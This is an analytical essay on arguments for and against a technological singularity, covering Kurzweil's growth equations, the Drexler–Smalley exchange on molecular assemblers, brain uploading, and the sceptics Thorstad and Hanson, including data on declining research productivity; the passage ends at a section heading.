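The formula's doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to just over 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2049. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 level, $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing in 2026 instead of 2023, and all human brains' worth in about 2066 instead of Kurzweil's date of 2049.

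Kurzweil's dates are not very sensitive to his estimate of the brain's computing power. He thought that simulating every neuron and connection in detail might take 10^19 calculations a second, a thousand times more than reproducing only what each brain region does. Using the higher figure delays the first date by less than nine years.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil also measured technology as a whole by the rate at which fundamentally new approaches replace old ones. He estimated, partly from a chart of milestones in the history of life and technology, that this rate doubles every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure is right if each decade's progress is calculated at the rate reached by the end of that decade, since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. If the rate rises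 smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. Either way, the total is about a thousand times that of the twentieth century.

Kurzweil also wrote that the world would make the next 20 years' worth of progress in 14 years, and the same again in seven. *Appendix L*, an online essay about his ideas, keeps halving the time. After fifteen rounds, or about 27 years, a twentieth century's worth of change would take roughly eight hours, which the essay calls a palpable absurdity.

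If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil assumes, successive blocks of 20 years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The times keep falling, but more and more slowly, and their total has no limit. After 27 years, the next block would still take almost three years. Kurzweil's "fourteen years, then seven" can suggest that the times keep halving. If they did, growth would be hyperbolic and progress would become infinite after 28 years. The objection is mistaken because his assumption does not lead to endless halving.

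### Why the curve never reaches infinity

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* derives this kind of growth in two ways. In the first, computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and this knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. That gives ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then assumed that spending on computing also grows exponentially, so that

dA/dt = ke^(ct)A

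where A is the level of knowledge and c is the growth rate of spending. The percentage growth rate of A is now ke^(ct), which itself grows exponentially, and Kurzweil called the result double-exponential growth. The weak point is the spending, because computing cannot take a growing share of the economy for ever. After that, spending on it can grow only as fast as the economy does.

The second derivation does not need extra spending. Kurzweil argued that a network with n users is worth about n log n, because each of the n users gets a benefit that rises with the logarithm of the network's size. He assumed that knowledge has a similar network effect on its own growth:

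dA/dt = kA log A

(His version has a further term in A, which shifts the curve but does not make it reach infinity.) To solve the equation, let u be the natural logarithm of A. Then

du/dt = (1/A) × dA/dt = k log A = ku

So u grows exponentially, as u₀e^(kt), where u₀ is its starting value. Since A is e^u,

A = e^(u₀e^(kt))

This is an exponential inside an exponential, and it is finite at every date t. If k is such that log A doubles every decade, then A squares every decade, so a level that starts at 2 becomes 4 after ten years, 16 after twenty, 256 after thirty and 65,536 after forty.

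The equation's result depends on the network effect it assumes. Bob Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, had proposed that a network's value grows as n². Replacing A log A with A² in the equation gives a growth exponent of 2 and a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil thought Metcalfe's rule overstated the effect, because if the internet doubled in size it would become more valuable to him, but not twice as valuable. His argument is reasonable for a network's value to its users, but that value is not obviously a guide to how fast knowledge grows.

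Any other exponent above 1 would also produce a singularity, although Moravec (2003) wrote in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that he was surprised to find that even 2 was enough.

One of Kurzweil's two reasons for preferring the double exponential was that it fits the trends so far. But with the same k, the speeds given by A log A and A^1.1 stay within a factor of four of each other while A rises from about 3 to 3 × 10^15. His formula for computing spans about 14 orders of magnitude over the twentieth century, so the data could probably fit either equation.

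His other reason was that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. This is a good reason to think that knowledge will not become literally infinite, but it also counts against endless double-exponential growth, so it does not favour one curve over the other. *Epilogue* (2005), the last chapter of the book, puts the capacity of the universe at about 10^90 calculations a second, and on Kurzweil's formula $1,000 would buy that capacity in about 2131. He expected physical limits to matter within a couple of centuries, so he was not claiming that the curve would continue for ever.

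Ord arrived at the same equation independently. Let A be the number of AI researchers. If each contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work, their combined effect is proportional to A log A. Ord considers this plausible but fragile, since growth would easily fall below this rate if researchers duplicated work or new ideas became harder to find.

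### How the merger would happen

Some critics had argued that technological change cannot keep accelerating, because people would soon be unable to think fast enough to keep up. Kurzweil replied that machines would take over the thinking. Good had expected intelligent machines to set off an explosion, but Kurzweil relied on them to continue an acceleration that was already under way. His curve for computing continues smoothly past the arrival of human-level AI.

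Kurzweil expected people to keep up by merging with the machines. The first step was to find out how the brain works. In 2005 he believed that brain-scanning resolution was doubling every year and that researchers already had good models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected detailed models of all of them within two decades, a forecast that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later disputed. He thought engineers could use these models to write software with human-level intelligence, and that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, meaning that their intelligence would be indistinguishable from a person's.

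The second step was to put machines into the brain. Doctors were already treating deafness and Parkinson's disease with implants, but surgery would not be practical for everyone. Kurzweil's solution was the nanobot, a robot the size of a blood cell or smaller. Patrick Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny* (2006) introduced an article for *The Futurist* in which Kurzweil explained what nanobots would do from about 2030. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with neurons. By communicating wirelessly with one another, they could add to the brain's hundred trillion connections and suppress existing ones. They would also link the brain to outside computers and to other people's brains. To create virtual reality, they would block the signals from a person's senses and supply artificial ones.

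After that, thought would gradually move to the machine part. Biological intelligence has a more or less fixed capacity, while Kurzweil expected the machine part to at least double in power every year. An implant with a thousandth of the brain's capacity would equal the brain after ten doublings and have a thousand times its capacity after twenty. People would eventually leave their biological bodies and could then back up their memories, skills and personalities.

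Kurzweil's best-known predictions are human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. The gap comes from his hardware forecasts. A computer that equals one brain would add almost nothing to the combined thinking power of ten billion people, his round figure for the population. But his formula predicts that shortly before 2050, $1,000 will buy as much computing power as all human brains provide, so a trillion dollars will buy a billion times as much. The later date therefore marks when he expects machines to have far more computing power than all human brains combined, and its calculation does not depend on people merging with machines.

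Kurzweil repeats both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel to his book. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that he has repeatedly given 2029 as the year when an AI will be able to do everything a human can. The essay also quotes him as saying that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI.

However, Kurzweil has changed the order of events. In the *Futurist* article, he expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025, slightly before human-level AI. In the 2024 book, he expects nanobots to connect people's brains to the cloud in the 2030s, after human-level AI. This would leave several years between machines matching people and people being able to merge with them. If Good was right about what such machines would do, the outcome could be decided during that time.

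### Whether people would take part

Good and Vinge thought superhuman machines might leave people behind. Kurzweil thinks people will be part of the Singularity, partly because the machines will be inside them and partly because he counts the machines as human. He wrote that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", since they will come from human civilisation and be based at least partly on the design of the human brain.

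J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher who commented on the *Futurist* article, thought Kurzweil avoided the problem of runaway AI by assuming that AI would copy the brain and so inherit human values. Hall expected AI to arrive well before anyone could scan a brain neuron by neuron, and pointed out that companies already relied on decision software that none of their managers understood. He was right that AI didn't require such a scan, since developers have built very capable systems by training them on text and other data.

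Kurzweil expected machines to seem like devoted servants to people who refuse to merge, because meeting all their needs would take only a trivial part of the machines' thinking power. But he also wrote in the *Futurist* article that superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled. If so, these people could not make the machines keep looking after them.

For people who do merge with machines, the main difficulty is speed. Vinge had already doubted whether an adult brain could make sense of a fast new channel. In an essay from about 2001, Kurzweil wrote that he did not mean "one thin pipe" between a brain and a computer (republished for the book's fifteenth anniversary in *celebrating*, Kurzweil 2020). He expected machine intelligence in billions of places in the brain, giving it a million times as many connections.

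That would let far more information cross between the two parts, but it would not make each exchange faster. Kurzweil estimates that a connection between neurons performs about 200 calculations a second, or one every five milliseconds. For a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person, waiting five milliseconds would be like a person waiting 83 minutes.

Computer engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to calculate how much a slow part holds back a faster one. Suppose that the biological brain has to do a fraction b of a task at its usual speed, and the machine then does the rest s times faster than the brain could. The whole task becomes faster by a factor of

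1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

If b is 10 per cent, a machine that is ten times faster makes the task go about five times faster, and a machine that is a million times faster still makes it go less than ten times faster. So the merged person can be much more capable than an ordinary one, but will not keep speeding up with the hardware unless b also keeps shrinking.

Kurzweil could reply that b will shrink because people will delegate. Someone could choose a goal and let the machine part carry out millions of steps before consulting the biological part again. This would work, but people can already delegate to computers without an implant, and the biological brain would do less and less of the thinking. It is hard to see how a merged mind could keep the biological brain closely involved and still run at the speed of its hardware. Chalmers had a similar reason for calling enhanced brains a first stage.

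Kurzweil accepts that the machine part will eventually do most of the thinking. His view depends on the person surviving the change, which he admitted he could not prove. In another of the essays on the anniversary page, he imagined that someone scanned him in his sleep and built a perfect copy. The copy would not be him, because he would still exist, and destroying the original would therefore end his life. Replacing his brain bit by bit would also leave only a new brain, so it should end his life too. But his body already replaces its own molecules within weeks, and he seems to survive that. He concluded that a person is probably a pattern rather than a particular collection of matter, but he could not explain why a copy with the same pattern would be someone else.

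## The argument from control over matter

If a person is a pattern of matter, as Kurzweil concluded, then anyone who could arrange matter at will could make a more capable pattern. This gives a separate argument for transhuman ability, which does not start from thinking machines or from a historical trend:

1. Minds and bodies are arrangements of matter.
2. Technology will let people make any arrangement that physics allows.
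3. Some of those arrangements are far more able than human beings.
4. So transhuman ability will be attainable.

### How the argument developed

The claim about minds and bodies is the oldest part of the argument. The eighteenth-century French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie argued in *L'Homme Machine* ("Man a Machine") that a human being is a mechanism. If so, people can in principle alter themselves as they alter other matter.

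The claim about technology comes from *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), a lecture the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology in December 1959. He asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one as they wanted. He could find no law of physics against it, and thought nobody had done it only because people are too big. One way to work at smaller scales was to build mechanical hands a quarter of normal size, which would copy an operator's movements and build hands a quarter of their own size. If every set built ten more, six rounds would produce a million sets at about one four-thousandth of full size. Feynman warned that engineers would have to stop at each stage to make the tools more accurate, and that very small parts would stick to whatever they touched.

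He also connected small machinery with thought, saying that a computer with millions of times as many elements could "make judgments" and choose its own methods of calculation. A computer able to recognise a face as a person does might have to be the size of the Pentagon if it were built from 1959 parts, so the elements had to shrink. He only passed on a friend's idea about improving people, which was a tiny surgeon that a patient could swallow, along with other small machines that might stay in the body to help a weak organ.

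In 1986 Drexler combined these ideas in *Engines of Creation*. He began by observing that the arrangement of atoms distinguishes coal from diamond and cancer from healthy tissue. People have always arranged atoms in bulk, and even a 1980s transistor contained trillions of them. As proof that finer control is possible, he cited the ribosome, a molecular machine in every living cell that builds proteins from instructions in a strand of RNA. In the book's foreword, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky applied the argument to human ability, saying he expected tiny devices to repair cells and make bodies faster and stronger. He also thought engineers could combine trillions of tiny processors into intelligent machines.

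In a 1996 letter, Yudkowsky applied the idea to the brain. The recipient had told *Fortune* that nothing should stop people from designing exactly the bodies they want, and Yudkowsky replied that they could redesign their minds too. They could extend short-term memory beyond seven items, speed up their neurons, add new ones and "rearrange them any way you wanted to". Some of these changes require much more knowledge than others. Speeding up every neuron by the same factor would not change the brain's design, but adding neurons means deciding what to connect them to, and rearranging them means knowing which arrangement would be better.

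### Whether technology could make any arrangement

Few participants in this debate deny that minds are arrangements of matter. Vinge mentions two well-known critics of machine intelligence, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, but both think the physical brain produces the mind. They object to the idea of minds that run as computer programs, so their objections would not apply to a brain assembled from atoms.

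The claim that technology can make any arrangement physics allows is too strong if read literally. Feynman excluded arrangements that are chemically unstable. Some stable objects may also be impossible to build piece by piece, just as a stone arch stands when complete but collapses during construction if there is no room for scaffolding.

Drexler proposed machines called assemblers, which would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions, but his wording about what they could build varied. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the subject, quotes the claim that assemblers could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, quotes Drexler's 1986 book as saying that they "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Drexler later told Open Philanthropy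 (2015) that he had not argued that assemblers could be universal in the strong sense. In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), he argued for a range of manufacturing systems with fewer input materials and fewer uses.

The argument needs only the assumption that people will be able to make one arrangement of matter far more capable than a human being, not that they will be able to make every arrangement.

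### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought assemblers were physically impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he imagined an assembler that uses tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction. He argued that the fingers would be too fat to fit around the reaction, because they would be made of atoms too. They would also be too sticky to release the atom they were moving, because it would bond to them. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes Smalley's conclusion that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

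Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December with three further letters and an introduction, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them. His assembler would position whole molecules, and bonds to neighbouring atoms would hold each atom in place during the reaction.

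In one of his proposed reactions, for example, a tool carries a reactive carbon atom on its tip, attached by a double bond. The tool pushes this atom into a strained bond between two carbon atoms on the workpiece, where it inserts without an energy barrier. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond, and pulls away to break the other half, leaving the carbon atom on the workpiece.

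Smalley replied that fingers would be no better at handling molecules than at handling atoms. He accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. A machine that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. Smalley overstated the need for water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents containing very little of it. But those solvents are still liquids, and Drexler's machines were supposed to work without any liquid.

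In his second letter, Drexler described a factory controlled by computers, without enzymes, living cells or swarms of robots. Conveyors would bring the molecules together, and devices of increasing size would join small parts into larger ones. Keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions, and holding them in the best position would let them collide more than a trillion times a second until they reacted. He calculated that with suitable molecules, each device could carry out about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer's digital switches. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose something else to build.

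Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually the wrong one. All the atoms near the reaction have to move in the right way at once, and he thought only an enzyme-like tool in a liquid could guide them. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Errors accumulate over many steps. If 1 per cent of steps fail, only about one in 23,000 parts that take a thousand steps will be perfect. If one step in a million fails, 37 per cent of parts that take a million steps will be perfect. A process that usually works could therefore be useless for large objects unless the machinery can detect and repair errors.

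The two men were also partly arguing about different machines. Smalley kept returning to the self-replicating "nanobot" because the assemblers in Drexler's 1986 book could copy themselves. Copying would make assembly faster. A single device placing a million atoms a second would take about 1.6 billion years to assemble a gram of carbon. After fifty doublings, about a thousand trillion devices could do the job in less than a minute. By 2003 Drexler was defending factories instead. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, he and others had found that microscopic replicators were far from the most efficient way to build things.

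The exchange ended without agreement on how many reactions would work. Drexler relied on calculations and on the fact that his book had survived ten years of scrutiny, while Smalley relied on his judgement as a chemist. Neither could point to an experiment with a working set of tools. Ribosomes prove that programmable molecular machines can exist, but not that such machines can work dry or make diamond. Smalley gave good reasons to expect difficulty but did not show that physical law makes the machines impossible. He also wrote that Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy showed that Drexler implicitly agreed with him, which does not follow. Drexler twice called for an independent scientific review, but Smalley did not take up the suggestion in his last letter.

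Even if Smalley was right about dry chemistry, a version of the argument still holds. He thought chemistry in water could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology", but that includes brain tissue, so engineers limited to biological materials might still be able to grow better brains. However, they could not build the very small, very fast computers that most versions of the argument depend on.

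### Possibility and forecast

Feynman was careful to say that he was discussing what the laws of physics allow, not how people would do it. *Nanosystems* also argued for feasibility in principle. Step 2 of the argument is the stronger claim that technology *will* let people make these arrangements.

Showing that such control over matter is possible does not show when it will be achieved. In his letters, Drexler describes several stages of work, starting with molecules that assemble themselves in liquid and using each set of machines to gain more control over the next. He thought this would take a coordinated engineering effort rather than a collection of separate science projects. The date therefore depends on whether anyone funds such an effort, as well as on chemistry.

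Some writers forecast a date anyway. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that molecular assembly would provide tools against poverty and disease by the 2020s, but nobody has yet built a general assembler. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity on a mailing list, Hanson complained that Drexler had written extensively about nanotechnology but, as far as he knew, had never publicly defended the dramatic opinions about its timing that he expressed in private.

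### Knowing which arrangement to make

Even with a perfect assembler, engineers would still have to find out which arrangement of matter would be more able than people. It is easy to accept that such arrangements exist, since computers already outdo everyone at particular tasks and, as Chalmers argued, evolution is unlikely to have reached the limit. Similarly, a burglar can set a combination lock to any number, but still has to know the right one or have time to try them all.

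In Feynman's lecture, someone else supplies the number. A chemist asks for a molecule with its atoms in certain places, and the physicist puts them there. Drexler described a real case of the gap in 1986. Biochemists could already direct cells to build any protein they could design, but they did not know how to design a chain of amino acids that would fold into a useful shape. (AI has since made this much easier.)

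Trying every arrangement would not work because there are too many. Feynman suggested storing one bit of information in a cube of 125 atoms. If each atom can be either of two metals, there are 2^125 possible cubes, or about 4 × 10^37. A laboratory that built and tested a billion billion of them every second would need about a hundred times the age of the universe to finish. If each of the brain's hundred trillion connections could only be strong or weak, the number of possible settings would have about 30 trillion digits.

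There are too many possibilities to search blindly, but design doesn't have to be as hard as a blind search. If each atom in the cube affected its performance separately, a designer could change one atom at a time, keep the changes that helped, and find the best cube in 126 tests. Design is hard because the best choice for one part depends on many others. A designer also wouldn't have to specify every connection in a brain. The human genome contains at most about six billion bits, too few to list the connections, so it must mostly hold rules for growing a brain that then learns. Those rules evolved as small improvements accumulated, though this took hundreds of millions of years.

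Drexler also argued that engineers can choose proteins whose folding is easy to predict, whereas scientists who try to predict how natural proteins fold have to work with the ones that exist. This is a good reply for struts, bearings and motors, but it is less clear that anyone could build a superhuman mind entirely from parts whose combined behaviour is easy to predict.

### Copying a brain instead

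Another reply is that a working design for a mind already exists in the human brain. In *The nanotech-uploading argument*, a message to the same mailing list, Bostrom (1998) argued for a singularity without assuming that anyone could write the software for a new kind of mind. He expected a general assembler in the first half of the twenty-first century, and thought it would let people scan human brains and run them on computers (uploading, or whole brain emulation). Drexler had sketched a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a brain. At that speed, an uploaded researcher would live through more than 2,000 years in a day.

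Bostrom thought the researchers would almost certainly use this time to design better computers. They could also run experiments in a laboratory that worked at molecular speed, without waiting for human assistants. He concluded that they could build larger computers and gather more raw materials within 24 hours, and that the singularity would come no later than uploading. That last step assumes that 2,000 years of thought by people is enough to solve the remaining problems, which is plausible for computer design but has no precedent.

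Copying a brain avoids most of the design problem. Making an exact physical copy would require no theory of how the brain works, but Chalmers objects that copying alone brings no improvement. Running the copy faster on a computer requires knowing which details of neurons matter and how to reproduce them. Modifying it requires knowing still more, although the uploads could try a change on a copy and keep it only if it helped. Searching this way, from something that already works, is far easier than starting from loose atoms.

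Vinge liked the proposal because it avoids most people's reasons for thinking machine minds impossible. But he wrote that its most conservative form gives only weak superhumanity, and that even immortality would leave people within the limits of "the original blueprint". In his 1993 paper, Vinge had qualified his example of a dog's mind running at high speed by saying that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog first. Doing so would require solving the design problem.

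### Which comes first

Control over matter could lead to superintelligence by providing better computers or making it possible to scan brains, as Feynman and Bostrom described. Superintelligence could also lead to control over matter, because a superhuman designer could work out how to build an assembler and what to make with it. Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to come first. In his letter, he told the nanotechnology enthusiast that merely human intelligence would be long gone before nanotechnology became a familiar part of life.

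The argument becomes circular if each technology is the only reason to expect the other, like two locked boxes that each contain the other's key. Let I be the amount by which the best designers surpass today's, and M the amount by which control over matter surpasses today's. If each grows only because of the other, then

dI/dt = aM

dM/dt = bI

where a and b measure how much each helps. If I and M both start at zero, they stay at zero, however large a and b are. If either starts above zero, both end up growing exponentially, at the rate √(ab). So the two technologies can speed each other up, but ordinary human research has to begin the process, and a case for the singularity has to show that it can.

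The mailing-list debate contains a mild example of mutual reliance. Yudkowsky wrote that he was only an amateur in nanotechnology and relied on Drexler for the claim that very fast computers were possible. If Drexler doubted that anyone could program such computers, Yudkowsky would reassure him in turn. Each man had his own reasons for believing his part was feasible, so the reliance was not circular. But a forecast that needs both parts is less likely to come true than either part alone. Yudkowsky avoided this weakness by adding that he could probably succeed with existing computers.

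In 1998 Vinge agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not bring a singularity, because tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. The result would resemble the "golden age" that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted, a time of plenty in which progress ends. According to Vinge, Stent had written that transhuman intelligence would be enough to make this forecast wrong.

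Vinge's reason is again the design gap. An assembler would greatly increase the number of things people could make, but people would be no better at deciding what to make or at fitting the results together. Progress might not stop altogether. Hanson pointed out in the same debate that people have always had far more ideas than they could put into practice, and economies have grown anyway. But Vinge meant growth at the pace at which people can design and absorb new things when he wrote of normal progress. An assembler that let people run their own minds a million times faster would be different, because it would already have produced superhuman intelligence of the weak kind.

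## The sceptics: why growth in intelligence might slow

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI systems may approach human intelligence, and asks whether they would then improve as fast, and for as long, as the singularity thesis requires. He sets aside other critics' doubts about whether a machine could ever be intelligent and whether anyone will build one soon. The paper appeared in the 2025 volume of *Philosophical Studies* and is one of the fullest recent statements of the sceptical case, though several of its arguments go back to a debate that Hanson organised in 1998.

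### The growth that the thesis needs

Most proponents have in mind machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Thorstad points out how much growth this takes. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, and if it doubled every two years, the increase would take twenty. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a much faster model, in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before the eighteenth month, and then goes to infinity.

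The growth also has to last. Thorstad's example is world population, which would have become infinite in 2026 if it had kept to the hyperbola fitted to it in 1960. It is now a little over eight billion. He concludes that very fast growth is, by default, unlikely to last long, so anyone who predicts that it will needs strong evidence.

How much a slowdown would weaken the singularity argument depends on the version. Bostrom thought the rise to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, while Chalmers allowed decades for each of his steps. A doubling every two years would be fast enough for Chalmers, and computer hardware kept up that pace for half a century.

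Bostrom expected a single project to gain control of the world because growth would be too fast for its rivals to catch up. Slower growth would give rivals time to catch up and governments time to respond. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad argues that people should worry about poverty, disease and authoritarian government rather than a singularity.

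### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. Drug companies, for example, won US approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but for less than one by the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.

Most of the evidence comes from four economists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), with the same title, explains the method. They defined research productivity as

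growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of people the money could hire. A fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth if research productivity is constant, but if productivity falls, the number of researchers must keep rising.

For chips, they assumed that the number of transistors grew by a steady 35 per cent a year, doubling every two years. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, and used patents to estimate how much of a conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, while the growth rate stayed the same. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. The fall is eightfold if the spending is counted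 more narrowly and 26-fold if it is counted more broadly.

They then did the same for the whole US economy, for crops, and for individual companies. For the economy, they used growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The table gives some of their results.

| What grew | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
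|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold |
| Transistors per chip | 1971 to 2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969 to 2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Wheat yields (seed research only) | 1969 to 2009 | 6-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Cotton yields (seeds and crop protection) | 1969 to 2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |

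Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year across the whole economy, so the invention of new technologies did not make up for slowing progress within existing ones. This measure is rougher than the one for chips, because the spending data include books, music and films. Almost all of the fall comes from the rise in research effort, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

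Part of the fall in research productivity may come from researchers duplicating one another's work, so that twice as many of them produce less than twice as many ideas. Halving the growth rate of research effort to allow for this, an adjustment Bloom and colleagues call extreme, would still leave a roughly fourfold fall for chips.

A more basic objection is that exponential growth is an odd standard. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the study, points out that chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s. The next doubling would add 32 million times as many transistors as the first one did, so it should be expected to take more people. Measured by the number of transistors they add, researchers have become far more productive. On the study's figures, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each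 researcher was adding about 165,000 times as many per year by 2014. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title.

### Why more researchers could make up for it

None of this refutes the thesis, because the study measures how much research each doubling takes, and AI would change how much research gets done. Chip companies had to find and pay people, so their research effort doubled only about once a decade. AIs that did research would run on chips, and anyone with enough chips could copy them.

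By the study's figures, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed for each further doubling doubled only about four times. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, it would have far outgrown the number needed, and progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

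A chip with twice as many transistors may not run twice as many researchers, and chip research also needs laboratories and very expensive machinery. But the example shows that falling research productivity does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad partly accepts this. In a footnote, he explains that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research produces, not how much research AI systems could supply. He replies that the fishing problem comes from the pond, not the fisher, so AI researchers cannot remove it, and that even a slow decline becomes large over many rounds of improvement. He is right about that, but growth in the number of researchers compounds too. The outcome depends on whether extra research raises progress by more than the growing difficulty lowers it, which is what the returns to research (r) measure.

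He also concedes that diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to going "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument applies to growth over many orders of magnitude, so it is better evidence against Bostrom's near-infinite curve than against the possibility that machines become moderately more capable than people within a few years.

### Hanson's objection: growth depends on more than intelligence

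Hanson records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of a singularity. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open debate followed.

Hanson's contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Hanson, More and colleagues, 1998) includes an early version of the fishing argument. People usually make the easiest improvements first, he argued, whereas proponents seemed to him to picture an engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter without the task getting harder. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable ideas early, and further schooling eventually adds less. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but at a steady pace. Computers had in effect made chip engineers much smarter for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because their design tasks had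 also become harder.

Hanson also questioned whether greater intelligence would lead to lasting faster economic growth. If better minds or faster computers suddenly made calculation cheaper, some goods would cost less to produce and output would rise. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year might jump by 10 per cent, but it would then return to 3 per cent growth. He saw little in the economics of growth to suggest that greater intelligence would permanently raise the rate.

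In the open debate, he also pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years without human brains becoming any faster. Over the previous century, it had not sped up much, even though computer processors had become vastly faster.

The programmer Hal Finney replied in a post that computers might so far have been too weak to matter. He argued that if their total power grew to millions of times that of all human brains, and their programs were about as good at solving problems, the world's problem-solving ability might grow by a similar factor. Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at their usual rate, the economy might double every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's singularity. But the economy would then be growing by about 41 per cent a year, more than ten times its usual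 rate, and many people would call that a singularity.

Yudkowsky answered that Hanson's comparisons all came from a world in which technology could not improve the minds that made it. Once it can, he argued, the speed of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, and human history is no longer a guide. This is a good reply to the argument about a one-time jump, since each jump would help produce the next, but such a feedback loop can be weak. Hanson had already granted that growth probably speeds up as the world economy gets larger. He thought this had been happening for millennia and saw no reason to expect more than the same gradual acceleration.

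Vinge mainly defended his claim that superhuman minds would be hard to understand. He added little about speed beyond his analogy with evolution. Hanson eventually gave up and wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

Hanson also expected growth to speed up eventually, but he disagreed with Vinge about the cause and the date. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) describes two modes of economic growth. In the familiar slow mode, growth depends on how patient people are about investing. In the fast mode, only the world's wealth limits investment. Hanson thought historical trends pointed to a switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half.

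### Bottlenecks

The philosopher Max More, another of the 1998 commentators, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of people and organisations working at their usual speed. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they had to reorganise their work first.

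Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in effect applies Amdahl's law: if one-tenth of a process cannot go faster, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and it would be surprising if all of them became thousands of times more efficient overnight. Thorstad adds that growth must eventually reach physical limits, which few proponents deny.

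Vinge replied that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend on people who had stayed behind. That is possible, but they would first have to build it with the slow infrastructure that already exists.

Bottlenecks are a strong argument against growth that becomes vertical within days, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into one year. The fixed part may also shrink if researchers find ways around it, for example by replacing some experiments with simulations.

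More also saw no reason to expect human-level machines to make themselves more intelligent, since people have not managed to do so. But people cannot copy themselves or edit their own brains, while engineers can change any part of an AI system they design. Chalmers emphasised this difference when he argued that AI would be "extendible".

### The complexity brake

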